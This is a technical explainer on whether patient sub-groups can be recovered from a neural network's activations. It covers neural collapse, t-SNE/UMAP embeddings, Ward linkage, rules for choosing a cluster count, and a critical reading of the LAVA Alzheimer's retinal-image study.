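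The merged classes also look nothing alike. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) suggests why this matters. A network can separate animals from vehicles by looking for features such as paws or wheels, without telling cats from dogs. But if one class contains cats and trucks and the other contains dogs and cars, no such shortcut exists, and separating the two classes requires largely the same boundaries as separating all four kinds. Compared with training on broad labels, training on narrow labels consistently improved accuracy on the cat-and-truck task but never on the animal-and-vehicle task. The paper measured accuracy rather than clusters, but the same reasoning suggests that merging airplanes with dogs practically forces a network to represent both.

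Yang and colleagues also tested similar sub-classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 narrow classes, officially grouped into 20 broad classes of five related ones. When they trained ResNet-18 on the 20 broad labels, the sub-classes were much less distinct. Bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though bicycles and motorcycles both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. The sub-classes separated much better when they merged the 100 classes at random instead. They saw the same tendency in artificial data, where they could control how similar two sub-classes were.

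Neighbouring stages of one disease are probably similar to each other, like crabs and lobsters, rather than clearly different, like airplanes and dogs. If retinal vessels gradually thin as Alzheimer's progresses, a network could use that thinning to detect patients at every stage. Its activations might still rise with the amount of thinning, but they would then form a continuous range rather than separate clusters. Merged-label tests on blood cells at successive stages of maturation are closer to this situation.

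Whether sub-groups survive also depends on the network. Yang and colleagues found them in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but not in VGG-18, a close relative of LAVA's VGG-16. VGG-18 collapsed to the five merged labels, and its last layer did not separate the original classes even early in training. The researchers could not explain why VGG-18 differed. LAVA's activations may retain more of the differences within a class, because its networks started from pre-trained weights and its analysis includes much earlier layers. Still, the ResNet-18 result is weak support for clustering a VGG network's activations.

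### Neurons that specialise

In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) studied how individual neurons respond to the sub-groups. They created artificial examples of 500 numbers each. Every example contained one of 30 patterns, each with five of the numbers switched on, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. They assigned the patterns to two classes and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to predict the class.

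Peiffer and colleagues followed each neuron's pre-activation, which is its weighted total before the function $\sigma$ is applied, and focused on the neurons with the most influence on the output. For each of these neurons, higher activations favor one of the two classes. Within that class, patterns that already had high average pre-activations moved higher during training, while those with low ones moved lower, an effect they call winner-take-most. Some neurons ended up separating patterns within a class more strongly than they separated the two classes.

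The proposed explanation centres on difficult examples, whose noise makes them resemble the other class. After a few epochs the network classifies most examples correctly, so the difficult ones account for most of the remaining loss and dominate the changes to the weights. An example that does not activate a neuron does not change that neuron's weights, because $\sigma$ is flat below zero. When a pattern activates the neuron strongly, many examples containing it push the weights towards detecting it. A weaker pattern has fewer such examples, and the difficult examples can outweigh them. Other neurons then have to detect the patterns that this neuron does not, so the neurons divide the patterns within the class between them.

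Peiffer and colleagues found that this requires three conditions:

- The hidden layer must have more than one neuron, since a pattern that loses in one neuron has to win in another.
- The training data must contain enough noise to produce difficult examples.
- The function $\sigma$ must be nonlinear.

With any one of these removed, the hidden neurons responded only to the two classes, and accuracy fell to about 80%. Too much noise was also harmful. When its standard deviation was 1.2, the network memorised examples instead of learning the patterns.

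A medical image classifier will usually meet all three conditions. But it is unclear whether its neurons would specialise in stages of a disease, because each stage shares most of its features with the next, whereas the artificial patterns were designed to be distinct. If neurons do specialise, the random starting weights affect which neuron responds most to which sub-group. Retraining a network from a new random start could therefore produce the same groups of patients but with different neurons responding to each, so it makes more sense to compare two runs by their groups of patients than neuron by neuron.

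### When the differences fade

How long training lasts is probably the most important factor that an analyst can control. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, analyse networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under their assumptions, the time needed to fit the training data and the time needed for the spread within classes to shrink scale as

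$$t_{\text{fit}} \sim \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1}, \qquad t_{\text{collapse}} \sim \frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ say how closely we want to approach a perfect fit and complete collapse. Weight decay appears only in the second expression. With $\lambda = 0.01$, collapse could take on the order of 100 times as long as fitting the data. Sakamoto and Sato saw this delay in a network trained on handwritten digits, and stronger weight decay shortened it. In a small artificial experiment by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, weight decay made no difference to how clearly sub-groups separated, perhaps because they trained for only 1,000 steps.

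Ordinary training often stops well before collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 on four standard datasets (two image, two text) and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of steps. A theoretical analysis in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) guarantees collapse in a three-layer network once both the loss and its gradient (the slope that training follows) are small. A classifier whose training stops when its accuracy on held-out images levels off may not have reached that point. It makes sense to save several copies of the network during training and cluster the activations from each, because the structure of the images appeared before that of the labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

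Sakamoto and Sato also prove a bound that helps to settle the apparent disagreement between the textbook and Yang and colleagues. Let $X$ be an image, $Y$ its label and $Z$ its last-layer activation vector after adding a little random noise of standard deviation $s$. Then

$$I(Z;X \mid Y) \le \frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \tilde g(X)-\mathbb{E}[\tilde g(X)\mid Y]\big\rVert^2$$

The left side is the information that $Z$ contains about the image beyond its label. On the right, $\tilde g(X)$ is the activation vector without noise, rescaled so that its length is at most 1, and the noise is measured on the same scale. If the noise stays the same, the extra information shrinks towards zero as the spread within classes does. In the one-neuron example above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would almost completely hide the difference between the two forms of the disease, because they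 are only 0.2 apart.

Software reads activations to many decimal places, so it can detect very small differences. But two photographs of the same eye also give slightly different activations, which acts much like noise. Sub-groups in a nearly collapsed layer are useful only if they differ by more than repeat photographs of one person do.

Switching to another common loss function is unlikely to prevent collapse. According to *A Good Start Matters* (2025), earlier studies found it with cross-entropy, focal loss and squared error, three standard choices for classifiers. Contrastive training offers more control. It works on pairs of images, pulling some activation vectors together and pushing others apart. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, study a mixture of two contrastive losses. One pulls together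 images of the same class and has weight $1-\alpha$, while the other ignores the labels, treats each image separately and has weight $\alpha$. They prove that the best solution avoids collapse exactly when

$$\alpha > \frac{mn-1+e^{m/((m-1)\tau)}}{mn-n+n\,e^{m/((m-1)\tau)}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of classes, $n$ is the number of images in each, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. For two classes of 100 images each and $\tau = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.046, so a small share of the second loss would be enough.

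Spread within a class would not guarantee sub-groups. In the solution that Lee and colleagues derive, all members of a class are equally far from one another, so they are spread out but form no clusters. Their theory assumes that activation vectors can take any position, regardless of what the images look like. In real networks, a moderate spread did preserve information useful for other tasks. On a set of 100 photograph classes, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the average variance within classes from 0.014 to 0.133. Average accuracy on 11 other image tasks rose slightly, from 68.0% to 69.1%, then fell to 63.1% at $\alpha = 1$, where training no longer used the labels.

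Temperature also affects ordinary classifiers, where it divides the output scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found that a high temperature, or output scores that start out small, leads to more compressed activations. In one ResNet-50 trained on 100 classes, the number of independent directions in the output scores fell from 99 to 27. They did not look for sub-classes, so the effect on patient sub-groups is a guess, but a high temperature seems a poor choice if the network's activations will be clustered.

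Wider layers may help. In the artificial data of Yang and colleagues, sub-groups separated more clearly when the hidden layer had more neurons. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, reach a related result for networks without the nonlinear function $\sigma$. They use the simpler trace ratio as their measure and show that each layer reduces it by the same factor. After $L$ layers of width $N$, the total reduction is approximately

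$$\frac{\mathrm{NC}_1^{(L)}}{\mathrm{NC}_1^{(0)}} \approx e^{-rL/N}$$

where $r$ depends on the data and the network. Deeper networks therefore compress classes more, and wider ones less. But the derivation assumes that all examples in a class are interchangeable, which rules out sub-groups from the start. It describes how the overall spread shrinks, and any sub-groups might fade faster or more slowly.

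Collapse can also make neurons output zero for a whole class. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets, well past the point of fitting the training data. By the end of training, for an average class, between 24% and 56% of the last hidden layer's neurons, depending on the dataset, output zero for every training image. Many of these neurons remained active for other classes. If this happened in a patient classifier, a neuron could be active for controls but output zero for all patients. It would then be as unhelpful for finding sub-groups as neuron P in the earlier table.

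The remaining neurons may be less dependable too. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto randomly split each class in half and compared the correlations between neurons' activations in the two halves. By the end of training, the difference between the halves was 14 to 242 times as large as at the start, depending on the dataset, and much of the increase remained after they removed neurons that were silent for many classes. Their classes had 500 to 6,000 training images each. With only 100 patient images, as in LAVA, the correlations in a collapsed layer could depend heavily on which patients were sampled.

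## Embedding the activations, clustering them with Ward linkage and cutting the tree

Many analysts embed the activation matrix in two dimensions before clustering it. Each patient is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, about 700 in LAVA. A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between points that vary in hundreds of directions. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each preserve different aspects of these distances, so their maps of the same patients can look very different.

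### What each map preserves

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The map shows the first two of these components. Two patients are at least as far apart in the full data as they are on the map, so patients who overlap on the map may still differ along later components.

How much the map leaves out depends on the data. In their review of embedding methods, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found that the first two components held nearly half the variance in two single-cell datasets, but only 5.8% in a human genome dataset. When the matrix contains both patients and controls, the first component may mostly separate the two classes, leaving little of the map to show differences among patients.

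PCA can also shrink the matrix before clustering. Two hundred points span at most 199 directions, so 199 components reproduce every distance between LAVA's images exactly. Analysts usually keep between 10 and 100, which removes noise but also any sub-group difference too small to appear in the leading components.

t-SNE concentrates on near neighbours. It turns the distances from patient $i$ to the others into probabilities:

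$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\big(-\lVert x_k-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation vector of patient $i$. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from patient to patient, so that everyone has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as the perplexity. t-SNE combines $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$ into a single value $P_{ij}$ for each pair, computes a similar value $Q_{ij}$ from the positions on the map, and moves the points around to reduce

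$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

This penalty is much heavier when close neighbours end up far apart on the map than when unrelated patients end up too close together, so long distances have little influence on the layout. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to each patient's surroundings, a tight cluster and a loose one can take up similar areas.

UMAP links each patient to a few nearest neighbours and then lays out the graph. It pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look more compact. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, t-SNE preserved nearest neighbours best, while PCA and a related method, multidimensional scaling (MDS), best reproduced the overall distances.

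### Clusters that appear only on the map

Disease stages are hard to map with t-SNE and UMAP because they may form a continuum. One of the four datasets contained 20,300 cells from laboratory-grown primate brain tissue, sampled between day 0 and day 120 of development. The tissue matures gradually, but UMAP and especially t-SNE showed separate clusters without the continuous path between them. Laplacian eigenmaps, another method that works from a graph of neighbours, put the cells in developmental order along its first axis. t-SNE could similarly split patients at successive stages of a disease into separate clusters.

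*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that a t-SNE map cannot show how strongly the data are clustered. If we add the same constant to every squared distance, the top and bottom of the fraction for $P_{j|i}$ shrink by the same factor, so $P_{j|i}$ stays the same. Suppose that patients in the same group are 1 apart and patients in different groups are 2 apart. If we add 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The groups now barely differ, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps as before.

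In real activation matrices, random noise in hundreds of neurons adds a similar amount to every squared distance between patients. t-SNE is insensitive to this added amount, so it may bring out real groups that the noise obscures. But the empty space between two clusters on the map does not measure how different their patients are.

Bergam and colleagues also took 200 points that were all almost equally far from one another. They changed the squared distances by no more than 1% and got very different t-SNE maps. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same points. They chose the changes deliberately, so the result shows what a map of 200 patients could conceal rather than what usually happens. In another test, they added one point at the average of 400 points that formed two clear clusters. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed.

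Analysts often misread these maps. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used embeddings to explore data. Seventy-five used t-SNE, 31 used UMAP, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Many used t-SNE or UMAP to compare cluster densities or the distances between clusters, which neither method preserves well. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) likewise found that analysts often assume the distances between clusters on such maps reflect distances in the original data.

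Jeon and colleagues recommend t-SNE and UMAP for spotting clusters, partly because participants in an earlier experiment found clusters best on these maps. Earlier theory had also shown that t-SNE displays well-separated clusters when the data contain them. The proof by Bergam and colleagues does not contradict this, because it concerns maps that display clear clusters when the data have almost none. Such false clusters are a greater risk than missed ones when nobody knows whether a disease has subtypes.

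Repeating the embedding does not remove that risk. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters change from run to run on some datasets, but on others the maps are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise. Clusters that change between runs are therefore suspect, but stability is only weak evidence that they are real.

### Looking at a map and clustering its output

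An analyst who uses a map only for viewing can check any apparent cluster against the full activation matrix. If the clustering algorithm runs on the map's coordinates, any false gap in the map becomes part of its input. De Bodt and colleagues therefore advise against clustering two-dimensional embeddings. They recommend clustering data with more dimensions and using the map only to explore and present it.

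Colouring the map by clinic or camera can reveal a possible confounder before clustering begins, if the points from one clinic or one camera sit together.

The advice is less settled for embeddings with five to ten dimensions. Some researchers have had promising results from clustering UMAP output of that size, and Sohoni and colleagues found that compressing activations with UMAP improved their clusters. De Bodt and colleagues think this approach needs more validation. Success on data with known sub-groups also does not show how often the approach would split a continuum into false sub-groups.

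Researchers have clustered both low-dimensional maps of a network's activations and the activations themselves. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) computed a vector for each image that describes how a network represents a concept such as "car". They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to a two-dimensional UMAP map of these vectors to illustrate how cars, buses and trucks overlap. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) clustered a layer's activations directly, because a map discards a lot of information and the viewer has to draw the clusters by hand. Clustering the activations directly is safer for a study of patients.

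### Why several peaks do not establish several groups

In the LAVA preprint, Yousefzadeh and colleagues used t-SNE to reduce the critical neurons' activations in each layer to two dimensions. They then drew density curves along each axis, with separate curves for patients and controls. Several curves had more than one peak. The researchers suggested that each peak could correspond to a sub-group and that the peaks reflected different mechanisms of prediction.

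The first problem is that t-SNE can create the gaps between the peaks, as it did with the developing brain cells. The second is that the axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning of their own, because rotating the map doesn't change the quantity that t-SNE minimises. If four equal clusters sit at the corners of a square, a density curve along an axis parallel to one side has two peaks, because each peak combines two clusters. If we rotate the map by 45 degrees, the curve along the same axis has three peaks, although there are still four clusters.

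The density curve depends on a smoothing width. Software draws it by placing a small bell curve on every patient and adding the curves up. For eight patients evenly spaced from 0 to 7, the total has eight peaks if each bell has a standard deviation of 0.3, but only one if the standard deviation is 1. A sample of 100 patient images can also produce extra peaks by chance. The peaks in LAVA's curves are a reason to look for sub-groups in the original activations, but not independent support for the clusters in its tree.

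### Ward linkage step by step

Ward linkage works with the distances between activation vectors and needs no map. It measures how spread out a cluster $G$ is by its sum of squares:

$$\mathrm{ESS}(G) = \sum_{i\in G}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_G\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{x}_G$ is the centre of the cluster, the average of its members' activation vectors. The cost of merging clusters $A$ and $B$ is the resulting increase in the total sum of squares:

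$$\delta(A,B) = \mathrm{ESS}(A\cup B)-\mathrm{ESS}(A)-\mathrm{ESS}(B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B\rVert^2$$

The second form holds because the new centre lies between the two old ones, closer to the larger cluster's, and the increase comes entirely from the distance between each old centre and the new one.

Starting from single patients, the algorithm makes the cheapest merge at each step, so $n$ patients take $n-1$ merges to form one cluster.

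The fraction in front of the squared distance grows with cluster size, so at a given distance, large clusters merge higher in the tree than small ones. The fraction is 0.5 for two single patients, 25 for two clusters of 50, and 4.75 for a cluster of 5 and a cluster of 95. If 5 of 100 patients have a rare form of a disease, their cluster would have to be 2.3 times as far from the other 95 to merge at the same height as two clusters of 50. Ward linkage tends to produce groups of similar size partly for this reason.

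After merging $A$ and $B$, the algorithm needs the cost of merging the new cluster with every other cluster $C$. It can calculate this from the costs it already has, without returning to the activations. Randriamihamison, Vialaneix and Neuvial (2019), in *Applicability and Interpretability of Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering With or Without Contiguity Constraints*, give the formula:

$$\delta(A\cup B,\,C) = \frac{(|A|+|C|)\,\delta(A,C)+(|B|+|C|)\,\delta(B,C)-|C|\,\delta(A,B)}{|A|+|B|+|C|}$$

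For example, let $A$ be a patient at 0, $B$ a patient at 1, and $C$ a cluster of two patients at 2 and 3. The three costs on the right are 4.17, 1.5 and 0.5, and the formula gives 4. The centres of $A \cup B$ and $C$ are at 0.5 and 2.5, so the fraction is 1 and the squared distance is 4, which gives the same result.

A naive version of the algorithm takes time proportional to $n^3$. Yousefzadeh and colleagues note that a better way of storing the distances between clusters reduces this to $n^2\log n$, and further optimisation to $n^2$. For 200 images there are 19,900 pairs, so any version is fast enough. UK Biobank has nearly 170,000 retinal photographs, which would make more than 14 billion pairs, and storing their distances would take over 100 gigabytes.

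Ward linkage never undoes a merge, so an early merge can rule out a better grouping later. Murtagh and Legendre (2011) point out in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* that finding the best possible grouping would require an exponentially long search, and that the sequence of merges is a practical approximation.

They also found that programs use the name "Ward" for different calculations. Two functions in the statistical language R gave different results for the same distances because one of them needed squared distances as input. Programs also differ in whether they use the merge costs or their square roots as the heights in the tree. A published dendrogram is hard to interpret unless the paper names the software and its settings.

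The LAVA preprint adds a complication. It prints the sum of squares with a division by the size of the cluster, which turns it into a variance:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_G\rVert^2$$

This formula is not Ward's criterion. If two clusters have the same centre and each has a variance of 1, the merged cluster also has a variance of 1, so the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, whereas Ward's criterion gives 0.

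The division is probably a misprint. The preprint cites Ambroise, Dehman and colleagues (2019). *Adjacency-constrained hierarchical clustering of a band similarity matrix with application to genomics* prints the formula with the same division but calculates merge costs with one that matches the standard criterion. LAVA's update formula is also the standard one, and it does not hold for the divided version. So the published tree most likely uses ordinary Ward costs, although only the code could confirm this.

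### Eight patients on a line

The eight evenly spaced patients show how the algorithm treats a continuum. Suppose that their positions represent how far a disease has progressed, with no gap anywhere between mild and severe. Several merges are equally cheap, and we break ties from the left:

| Merges | Clusters afterwards | Cost of each merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7} | 0.5 |
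| 5 and 6 | {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6, 7} | 4 |
| 7 | All eight patients | 32 |

The merges increase the within-cluster sum of squares by a total of 42, the sum of the squared distances of all eight patients from their average position of 3.5. The last merge accounts for 76% of that total. On a dendrogram, two long branches would meet far above everything else, and an analyst might report two distinct groups, mild and severe, even though the patients at 3 and 4 are no further apart than any other neighbours.

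Adding more patients would not shrink the large jump at the last merge. If we place 16, 32 or any larger power of two evenly on a line, the last merge still increases the within-cluster sum of squares by eight times as much as the merge before it, and accounts for about three quarters of the total increase. The jump is large because both the size of the clusters and the distance between their centres grow with each round of merging.

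The boundary between the groups is arbitrary too. If the algorithm breaks ties differently, it can first merge 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6, and end with a group of five and a group of three. The last merge then increases the within-group sum of squares by 30. In real data, small differences between photographs could decide near-ties and move patients in the middle of the range from one group to the other.

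The tree also does not put the groups in order. At every merge, we can swap the left and right branches without changing the clustering. A tree cut into seven groups therefore allows 64 left-to-right orders. If the groups seem to run from healthy to severely ill, that order needs support from another source, such as the positions of the cluster centres or clinical measurements.

Noise affects the heights in a Ward dendrogram but not necessarily the merges. Adding the same constant to every squared distance raises every Ward cost by half that constant, so the merges happen in the same order but their heights become more alike. Unlike a t-SNE map, a Ward dendrogram can therefore show that clusters are barely separated. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,638 blood cells and an artificial copy in which they made the distances nearly equal. The t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable,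 but the dendrograms showed the difference.

### Choosing where to cut

Cutting the tree at a given height undoes all the merges above it. The simplest rule is to cut at the largest jump in merge height, which assumes that a large jump marks a real boundary. For the eight patients, this rule gives two groups. LAVA chose its seven groups by judgement, based on the tree and the UMAP map, rather than by a formal rule.

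The silhouette compares each patient's own cluster with the nearest other cluster:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from patient $i$ to the other members of the same cluster, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when a cluster is compact and well separated, and negative when the patient is closer to another cluster. The analyst averages it over all patients and chooses the number of groups with the highest average. For the eight patients, the average is 0.54 with two groups, 0.41 with three and 0.40 with four. A common rule of thumb counts anything above 0.5 as reasonable structure, so the two-group split meets the threshold even though the patients lie on a continuum.

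The silhouette favours clusters that are compact compared with the distance between them, so it penalises long or curved clusters even when they are real. It is also undefined for a single group, because $b(i)$ requires a second cluster, so it can only rank different ways of dividing the patients.

The Calinski-Harabasz index has the same limitation. It compares the spread between $k$ clusters with the spread within them:

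$$\mathrm{CH}(k) = \frac{B_k/(k-1)}{W_k/(n-k)}$$

$W_k$ is the total of the clusters' sums of squares, and $B_k$ is the sum of squares of all patients minus $W_k$. The divisions adjust for the number of clusters, since $W_k$ always falls as $k$ rises. This index uses the quantity that Ward linkage keeps small, so it favours the same compact clusters. For the eight patients, the index is 19.2 with two groups, 15 with three and 26.7 with four. Choosing the highest value gives four groups, whereas the silhouette gives two.

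Ambroise and colleagues offer a "broken stick" rule. Starting at the top of the tree, we accept each split that reduces the spread by more than we would expect if the total were a stick broken at random. The tree of eight patients has seven splits, and the longest of seven random pieces averages 37% of the stick. The top split accounts for 76% of the total, so we accept it. The next accounts for less than 10%, below the 23% average for the second-longest piece, so we stop at two groups. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, the rule has no statistical justification.

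The gap statistic compares the data with artificial data that have no groups:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log W_k^{\mathrm{ref}}\big]-\log W_k$$

The first term is the average of $\log W_k$ over many artificial datasets, usually with points scattered evenly over the range of the real data. A large gap means that the real patients form tighter clusters than the artificial points. The usual rule chooses the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least the gap for $k+1$ minus an allowance for random error. This rule can choose a single group, and it does so for the eight patients because points scattered at random along the same line split into two about as cleanly as they do.

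| Rule | Groups among the eight patients | Can it choose one group? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest jump | 2 | No |
| Silhouette | 2 | No |
| Calinski-Harabasz | 4 | No |
| Broken stick | 2 | Yes |
| Gap statistic | 1 | Yes |

The gap statistic depends on how we generate the artificial data. Suppose a disease changes the activations of 700 neurons together, so that patients lie along one line through the 700-dimensional space. If we generate the artificial values separately for each neuron, the points will fill the whole space, and the line of patients will look strongly clustered by comparison. Generating the values along the principal components avoids this problem for a straight line, but a curved continuum may still look like several groups. Formal significance tests have the same difficulty, because they also require us to define what patients without sub-groups would look like.

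None of these rules can establish how many subtypes a disease has. Agreement among several of them makes the choice of number less arbitrary, but three of the five agree on two groups even for patients who have no subtypes.

### Restricting which clusters can merge

A connectivity constraint is a graph that limits which clusters can merge. At first, two patients can merge only if the graph links them. After that, a merged cluster can merge with any cluster that was linked to either of its parts. Among the permitted merges, the algorithm still chooses the one that least increases the within-cluster sum of squares.

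Allowing only neighbours to merge suits data with a natural layout. Ambroise and colleagues cluster positions along a chromosome this way, so each cluster is an unbroken stretch of DNA. The constraint also saves time because the algorithm compares far fewer pairs.

When the graph fits the data, it can even improve the result. Randriamihamison and colleagues clustered 4,864 segments of a human chromosome by how often they touch each other in the cell. They then scrambled part of the data to weaken the link between contact and position. With 15% to 30% of it scrambled, the constrained version often found groups with a lower total sum of squares than ordinary Ward linkage. The constraint prevented some merges that would have added little to the sum of squares at first but led to worse groups later.

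Unlike positions on a chromosome, patients have no fixed order, so the analyst has to create the graph. The analyst can link each patient to the few others with the most similar activations, which lets a cluster follow a curved band of patients. LAVA instead built its graph from the diagnoses, which adds to the circularity described earlier. If the graph consists of separate pieces, they can't merge unless the software adds links between them, and the graph determines the top of the tree regardless of the activations.

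Constraints also make the dendrogram harder to read. Suppose that patients A and C both have a value of 0 and patient B has a value of 2, and that the graph links A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Ordinary Ward linkage would merge A and C first, which adds nothing to the within-cluster sum of squares. With the constraint, A has to merge with B, which adds 2. C then joins them and adds only 0.67, so the later merge is lower in the tree than the earlier one. Randriamihamison and colleagues call this a reversal. When reversals occur, a horizontal cut may produce groups that did not exist at any step of the algorithm. Using the total within-cluster sum of squares as the height avoids this for ordinary distances, because that total never falls as clusters merge.

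### Other clustering algorithms

k-means also tries to minimise the total sum of squares, for a number of groups chosen in advance. It places that many centres, assigns each patient to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patients and repeats. Patients can change groups along the way, which Ward linkage does not allow. On the other hand, the result depends on where the centres start, and there is no tree to show how the groups relate to one another.

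Average linkage, which Bourgeais and colleagues used, compares clusters by the average distance between their members, regardless of cluster size. HDBSCAN finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of the number of clusters, and the method can leave unusual patients out of every cluster.

The choice can decide whether a rare subtype appears. Take the same eight patients and add two more, both at 10, who have a rare form of the disease. The gap between them and the nearest other patient is three times the usual spacing. The table shows the results when we ask for two groups, or in the case of HDBSCAN, when we set the minimum cluster size to two:

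| Algorithm | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ward linkage | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7, and both at 10 |
| k-means (best solution) | 0 to 5 | 6, 7, and both at 10 |
| Average linkage | 0 to 7 | Both at 10 |
| HDBSCAN | 0 to 7 | Both at 10 |

Ward linkage cuts the continuum in half and adds the two rare patients to the more severe half. k-means finds a better solution by the same criterion, with a total within-cluster sum of squares of 30.25 instead of 37, but it still does not isolate them. The criterion itself causes the failure, since the grouping that isolates them has a worse total of 42.

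Average linkage is not always better. If we replace the two rare patients with a single patient at 10 whose photograph was blurred, average linkage puts that patient in a separate group, whereas Ward linkage groups the patient with the upper half of the range. HDBSCAN would also miss the rare pair if we set the minimum cluster size to three or more. Because it uses density, it seems well suited to telling a continuum from separate groups, but density is hard to estimate with a few hundred patients and 700 neurons, since distances in so many dimensions tend to be similar.

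Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN for *Neural Activation Patterns* because it needs few settings and copes with noise. They first divided each neuron's activations by its largest absolute activation, so that zero would still mean that a feature was absent. They wanted to find groups of images that a layer treats alike and then look at the images in each group, so they could leave out any image that fit no pattern. Researchers who want to give every patient a stage or subtype cannot leave anyone out. This is one practical reason to prefer a tree, but cutting a tree also assigns a group to patients who belong to none.

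## The Alzheimer's retinal study, examined step by step

Yousefzadeh and colleagues concluded that LAVA's seven groups follow the course of Alzheimer's disease, from healthy people to severe cases. They also proposed using the groups to estimate where a new person falls on this course from a photograph of the eye. Judging these claims requires comparing the groups with facts about the patients and determining how much the diagnoses had already shaped the groups.

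### The people and the photographs

In June 2019, roughly 500,000 volunteers were in UK Biobank. Of these, 1,005 were recorded as having Alzheimer's, and 111 of those with Alzheimer's had retinal photographs. Yousefzadeh and colleagues selected 100 images of 61 patients by hand. They required clearly visible vessels, no other neurodegenerative disease, and a diagnosis made after the person's first visit to UK Biobank. For comparison, they used 100 images of 80 people of similar age and sex who had no dementia diagnosis. The average age was 64.5 for patients and 63.9 for controls.

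A program called AutoMorph traced the vessels, and the researchers trained VGG-16 on the resulting maps. They kept all of each person's images in the same cross-validation fold, so the model was always tested on people who were not in its training data. Over five repetitions, the average accuracy was 71.4% and the best was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the person who selected the images by hand knew the diagnoses, patients' photographs could have ended up slightly sharper or blurrier than those of controls, and the network could have learned that difference. The published description doesn't mention whether the selection was blind.

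### Seven groups and a proposed order

After choosing about 700 neurons by how well they predicted the diagnosis, the researchers clustered all 200 images with a constrained form of Ward linkage. The supplement to the preprint gives the resulting groups ("CN" stands for cognitively normal and "AD" for Alzheimer's disease):

| Group | Images of patients | Images of controls |
|---|---|---|
| CN-1 | 0 | 15 |
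| CN-2 | 0 | 39 |
| CN-3 | 0 | 15 |
| Mixed | 31 | 31 |
| AD-1 | 21 | 0 |
| AD-2 | 30 | 0 |
| AD-3 | 18 | 0 |

Yousefzadeh and colleagues compared the groups on three short touchscreen tests:

- Pairs matching asks people to memorise where six pairs of cards lie, and counts their errors.
- Prospective memory tells people to touch an orange circle later on, when the screen will ask for a blue square. They pass if they remember at the first attempt.
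- Fluid intelligence consists of 13 reasoning questions with a two-minute limit.

They rescaled each test to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the three into an "AD score", with 0 for the healthiest.

They also took two measurements from the vessel maps. Vessel density is the share of pixels that belong to a vessel. Fractal dimension describes how intricately the vessels branch. To calculate it, one covers the map with boxes of side $\varepsilon$, counts the number $N(\varepsilon)$ that contain part of a vessel, and sees how fast the count grows as the boxes shrink:

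$$D = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

A straight line has a dimension of 1 and a filled area has a dimension of 2. A branching network of vessels has a dimension between the two.

Patients did worse than controls on all five measures (p < 0.01). Across the seven groups, the cognitive measures worsened in sequence from CN-1 to AD-3, and the vessel measures also declined. The researchers took this as evidence that the groups reflect a continuum of disease, and suggested that the mixed group might include controls at risk of Alzheimer's.

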